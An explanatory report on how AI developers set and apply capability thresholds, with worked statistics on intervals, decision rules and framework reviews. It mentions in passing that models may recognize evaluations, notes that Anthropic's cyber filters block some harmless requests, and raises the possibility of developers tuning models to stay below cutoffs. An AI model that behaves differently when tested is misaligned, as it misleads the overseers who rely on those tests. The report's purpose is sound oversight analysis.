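The simplest cutoff is a fixed score, such as the one Anthropic used for automated AI research in a test of how much a model could speed up a computing task. The forum post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with one experimental set-up, well above the cutoff of 100-fold. A 300-fold speed-up represented about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still did not conclude that the model had reached the capability threshold. According to the post, it based this decision mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. A score below the cutoff could rule out the capability, but a model that scored above it might still lack the capability.

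Other cutoffs are relative to human performance, such as the 80th percentile of experts, which OpenAI uses in biology. Anthropic also compares new models with old ones. The blogger thezvi describes the reasoning in the post *Claude Opus 5*, a review of a July 2026 release. Opus 5 was judged not to have reached certain thresholds because it was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which had not reached them.

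Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first level of cyber uplift but not the level itself, and it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. A developer can calculate the gap between an alert threshold and the cutoff above it, known as the safety buffer, as follows:

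buffer = monthly gain × months between tests + margin for measurement error.

Suppose scores rise by 2 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and the test has about 40 tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly 8 points. The buffer is the 6 points of progress expected between tests plus a one-sided 95% margin of 1.645 × 8, or about 13 points, for a total of 19 points. With a cutoff of 70%, the alert threshold would be 51%. If progress doubled in speed, the alert threshold would have to fall to 45%.

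A developer can also treat a model as having reached a capability level because the developer cannot rule it out. This reverses the burden of proof, so weak evidence leads to more safeguards instead of fewer.

### OpenAI's High and Critical designations in cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework defines its cyber levels in words. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

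In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The tests included hacking contests, known software flaws and simulated networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but could not rule it out. In August it took the same position on whether GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. On September 1 it designated Astra as Critical, and it limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group.

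Although the tests gave exact scores, the thresholds did not specify what score would cross them. Astra did well on ExploitBench, even with newly disclosed flaws, but the flaws were all in a single browser component. The test could not show how the model would do against many different systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results applied to them.

"Cannot rule out" also does not specify how unlikely a capability must be before a developer may dismiss it. A company that requires the probability to be below 1% will add safeguards much earlier than one that accepts up to 20%, although both could use the same phrase.

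### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic also states its chemical and biological thresholds in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

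The evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from exercises with people and automated tests. The tasks relevant to CB-2 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered viral shells would package correctly. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. Across the tests, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic therefore kept the biological safeguards it already used for the Fable models. The card's summary gives no score that would have placed the model at CB-2. Anthropic instead judged that certain weaknesses prevent a model from standing in for an expert, and that Opus 5.5 still had them.

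The wording of the threshold had recently changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, the older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This appears harder to meet, because a model might help a competent team a good deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an updated threshold.

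Results for the next model show how hard it is to place CB-2 on any scale. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific projects. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was.

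These figures support different conclusions, and none of them has a published cutoff. An increase of almost 80% in working days between two models would be important if the threshold concerned time saved, while a score of 3 out of 10 might be decisive if it concerned feasibility. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubts that the method would give warning before a model reaches that threshold.

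Comparing each model with the previous one adds to that risk. Each release may be only slightly better than the last, so a developer could clear ten in a row because little had changed since the previous one, even if the tenth was far ahead of the first. Comparing each release with one fixed reference model would show the total gain.

### A twofold acceleration of research

One way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to cause a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI has a similar threshold, one level of which requires a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

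Determining whether AI has doubled the pace of progress requires a measure of progress, a baseline period and a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Anthropic's measures include an in-house research benchmark, estimates of acceleration across the company, and the trend in its index of benchmark scores. In September, it concluded that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

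Estimates then rose towards the cutoff. The Opus 5.5 card had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, Infobae reports. In November METR estimated 1.9 from the index after including models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR called its overall estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3. It also noted that progress in the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case the ratio exaggerates the acceleration.

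METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If that share applies to the increase above the old pace, then a total speed-up of 1.9 includes an AI-attributable speed-up of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling. That is above METR's central estimate but inside its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data therefore do not support a confident claim either way about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

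Anthropic said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of research. thezvi objects that the evidence does not justify confidence in this, and cites an estimate of 1.88 with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. A developer would treat the model as below the cutoff if it acted on the best estimate, but as above it if it acted whenever it could not rule out a doubling.

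The day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic revealed in a share-offering document that it had determined the threshold was met. For the policy to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expected from future models. Like an alert threshold, the word "expect" allows a decision before the measurement is conclusive. But it also makes the date of the decision depend on a forecast, and outsiders can't easily check when the company first had grounds to make one.

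METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is serious.

### Exact intervals for small tests

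Suppose a model completes 12 of 20 dangerous tasks, an estimated success rate of 60%, and the cutoff is 70%. If the tasks are independent draws from the kind of task the developer cares about, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval of 36% to 81% for the true success rate. A model with a true rate at the upper end would complete 12 or fewer tasks only 2.5% of the time, and one at the lower end would complete 12 or more only 2.5% of the time. The cutoff lies well inside this interval, and a model whose true rate was exactly 70% would complete 12 or fewer tasks about 23% of the time.

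Many evaluators use a normal approximation instead:

*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of tasks. This works well for 12 in 20 but badly when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. The table adds two results from developers' reports. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to speed up a web application. GPT-5 solved none of the four hard challenges in Pattern Labs' security test.

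| Result | Estimate | Normal approximation | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 81% | 36% to 81% |
| 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 93% to 102% | 87% to 99.9% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 60% |

In the last row, the approximation makes four failures look like proof that the model can never succeed. If a model's true success rate is 95%, the approximate interval from 20 tasks contains that rate only about 64% of the time, because the model often succeeds at all 20 and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate is, but it is often wider than necessary.

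### Repeated and related tasks

An exact interval is still wrong if the results are not independent. Suppose the developer runs each of the 20 tasks ten times, and the model succeeds in 120 of 200 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 53% to 67%, which lies entirely below the cutoff. But if the model always solves 12 of the tasks and never solves the other eight, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks. The correct interval is again 36% to 81%, so an analyst who treated the attempts as independent would wrongly clear the model.

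Real results usually lie between these extremes. A clustered standard error handles them by adding up the deviations from the average within each task, or family of tasks, before squaring them:

SE² = (sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)/*n*².

Here *n* is the total number of attempts. If a model's attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations have the same sign, and the squared sum becomes large. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 200 attempts give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the approximate interval is 44% to 76%. The formula tends to underestimate the error when there are few clusters, so it is poorly suited to a test with five families of tasks.

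TroubleshootingBench has three questions for each of its 52 protocols. If each question counts once and answers within a protocol have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 95% interval around Astra's 48.4% is about 38% to 58%, all of it above the 36.4% cutoff. The cutoff is more uncertain than the score, since it comes from twelve experts.

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed before the test. If the analyst considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, 12 successes in 20 attempts give a beta distribution with parameters 13 and 9. Its central 95% runs from 38% to 78%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 70% is about 15%.

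The result depends on the prior. If earlier models of this kind averaged 70%, and the analyst gives that record the weight of 20 tasks, the chance of exceeding the cutoff rises to about 26%. A hierarchical model can estimate the weight from the data and also account for families of tasks. This is a form of partial pooling and has the same weakness when a model is unusually capable.

### Acting on the estimate or on the upper bound

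A developer needs a rule for acting on an estimate and its interval. It could use the estimate alone and treat a model as dangerous if the model completes at least 14 of 20 tasks. It could be more cautious and clear the model only if the upper end of the exact interval is below 70%, which requires nine successes or fewer. Or it could wait for strong evidence of danger and act only if the lower end is above 70%, which requires at least 19 successes. The table gives the chance that each rule leads to safeguards.

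| True success rate | Act on the estimate | Act unless the upper end is below 70% | Act only if the lower end is above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 25% | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 61% | 98% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 91% | over 99.9% | 7% |

A developer that acts on the estimate would miss a model exactly at the cutoff almost 40% of the time. The cautious rule almost never misses such a model, but it puts safeguards on most models with a true success rate of 50%. A developer that waits for strong evidence of danger would miss 93% of models with a true success rate of 80%.

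With 12 successes, only the cautious rule leads to action, and OpenAI's precautionary designations resemble that rule. Anthropic's finding that its measures "do not show" a doubling is closer to waiting for strong evidence, although the company later acted on its expectations.

The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Missing a dangerous model could contribute to an attack, while a false alarm delays releases and blocks legitimate work. Anthropic accepted some false alarms with Fable 5.1, whose cyber filters have a wider safety margin and, it acknowledges, still block some harmless requests. It described the wider margin for Opus 5.5 as temporary while it worked to reduce false positives.

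If *P* is the probability that the model is above the cutoff, adding safeguards minimizes the expected cost when

*P* > cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

In the example, *P* is about 15%, so the developer should act if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. With the prior based on earlier models, that ratio falls to about three. Relying on the estimate alone is therefore reasonable only if the two errors are about equally bad, which is hard to believe for biological weapons.

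The cautious rule also gives a developer a reason to run larger tests. With 200 independent tasks, the chance of a false alarm for a model with a true rate of 60% falls from 87% to about 17%. The rule that waits for strong evidence favours developers who run small tests, because the lower limit from a small test seldom exceeds the cutoff.

### Uncertainties outside the interval

A binomial interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks and attempts were in the test. It leaves out several larger sources of error.

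Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. More elicitation can reveal abilities that a first test missed, so too little of it mostly leads to understating capabilities, which is the unsafe direction. In the worked example, if a better prompt helped the model solve two more tasks, its score would rise to exactly 70%. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining its elicitation methods, but five of the twelve companies they assessed scored zero.

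The interval also assumes that the developer drew the tasks at random from everything an attacker might attempt. Test writers instead choose tasks they can build and grade, as METR did for its suite. Leaving out that suite's public tasks cut one model's time horizon by 40%. If a developer forecasts a tail quantile, the choice of tail model adds an error that can exceed the sampling error. Distribution shift may make the interval irrelevant, for example when attackers start using tools the test did not include.

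Anthropic discusses some of these problems qualitatively. Its August assessment lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. These warnings are useful, but Anthropic doesn't widen any published interval to account for them. A developer could quantify some of them by repeating a test with different prompts, tasks and graders and reporting the range of results.

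### What reviews have found

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

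Companies set even fewer numerical thresholds for safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, and none scored above 10% on this measure. No company defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but Stelling and colleagues found no statement of what probability of such harm is too high. Without that probability, nobody can work out the test score at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

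Seven of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on their commitments about how often to test. A developer that doesn't know when its next test will take place cannot calculate how much progress its safety buffer should allow for. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computation between tests.

Stelling and colleagues' scores reflect whether a framework includes a threshold, not whether the threshold is in the right place, so a company could score well with a cutoff that is far too high. They assessed only public documents, and a company may do more in private. Some of the results are out of date because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The newer policy may not set firmer numbers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that it relies on flexibility and strong arguments,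 and therefore on trust.

Reviewers with access to private data can check more, but readers may not see that data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without it, outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

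### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, covers reports on chemical and biological evaluations. Under it, developers should explain which threat each test addresses, how they built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how uncertain the results are. They should also describe any human comparison group and state what results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic's account of CB-2 lacks this last piece of information.

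*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Capability thresholds nearly always concern the wider population. In the example with 20 tasks and 200 attempts, enough repeats would determine accuracy on those 20 tasks almost perfectly, but the interval for accuracy on the wider population would still be 36% to 81%. NIST shows how to estimate accuracy on the wider population with statistical models that account for differences in difficulty between questions.

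Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Besides reporting, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin, which must account for errors such as poor elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage companies from publishing numbers, because a vague threshold is harder to violate than a precise one.

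None of these documents sets a confidence level at which a developer must act, so a company could report an interval of 36% to 81% and still choose whichever decision rule it preferred.

### The case for judgement

There are good reasons not to rely on a score alone. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, yet Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them, and it measured influence on simulated people. If those objections are right, safeguards triggered automatically by the score would have been a response to a flaw in the test. Reviewers can also consider faults that an average score hides, such as a model's failure to recognize which technical details matter.

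Precise cutoffs also encourage gaming. A developer can train a model to stay just below a cutoff, choose a favourable scoring rule, or withdraw the cutoff. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version, released in August 2025, omitted. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber capabilities. The timing doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds.

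But judgement is at least as open to bias, particularly when it comes from employees of the company that wants to release the model. Developers also tend to turn to judgement just as a model crosses a cutoff, when a prior commitment would matter most. Anthropic found reasons to discount high results for Opus 4.6's research speed-up and Mythos 5.1's manipulation score. Those reasons may have been sound, but they would be more credible if Anthropic had published them before the tests.

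Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and for erring on the side of safety when data are limited. One way to apply this is to require safeguards for any model that crosses the cutoff, and to let the developer relax them only after it publishes evidence that the test was misleading and an outside reviewer agrees.
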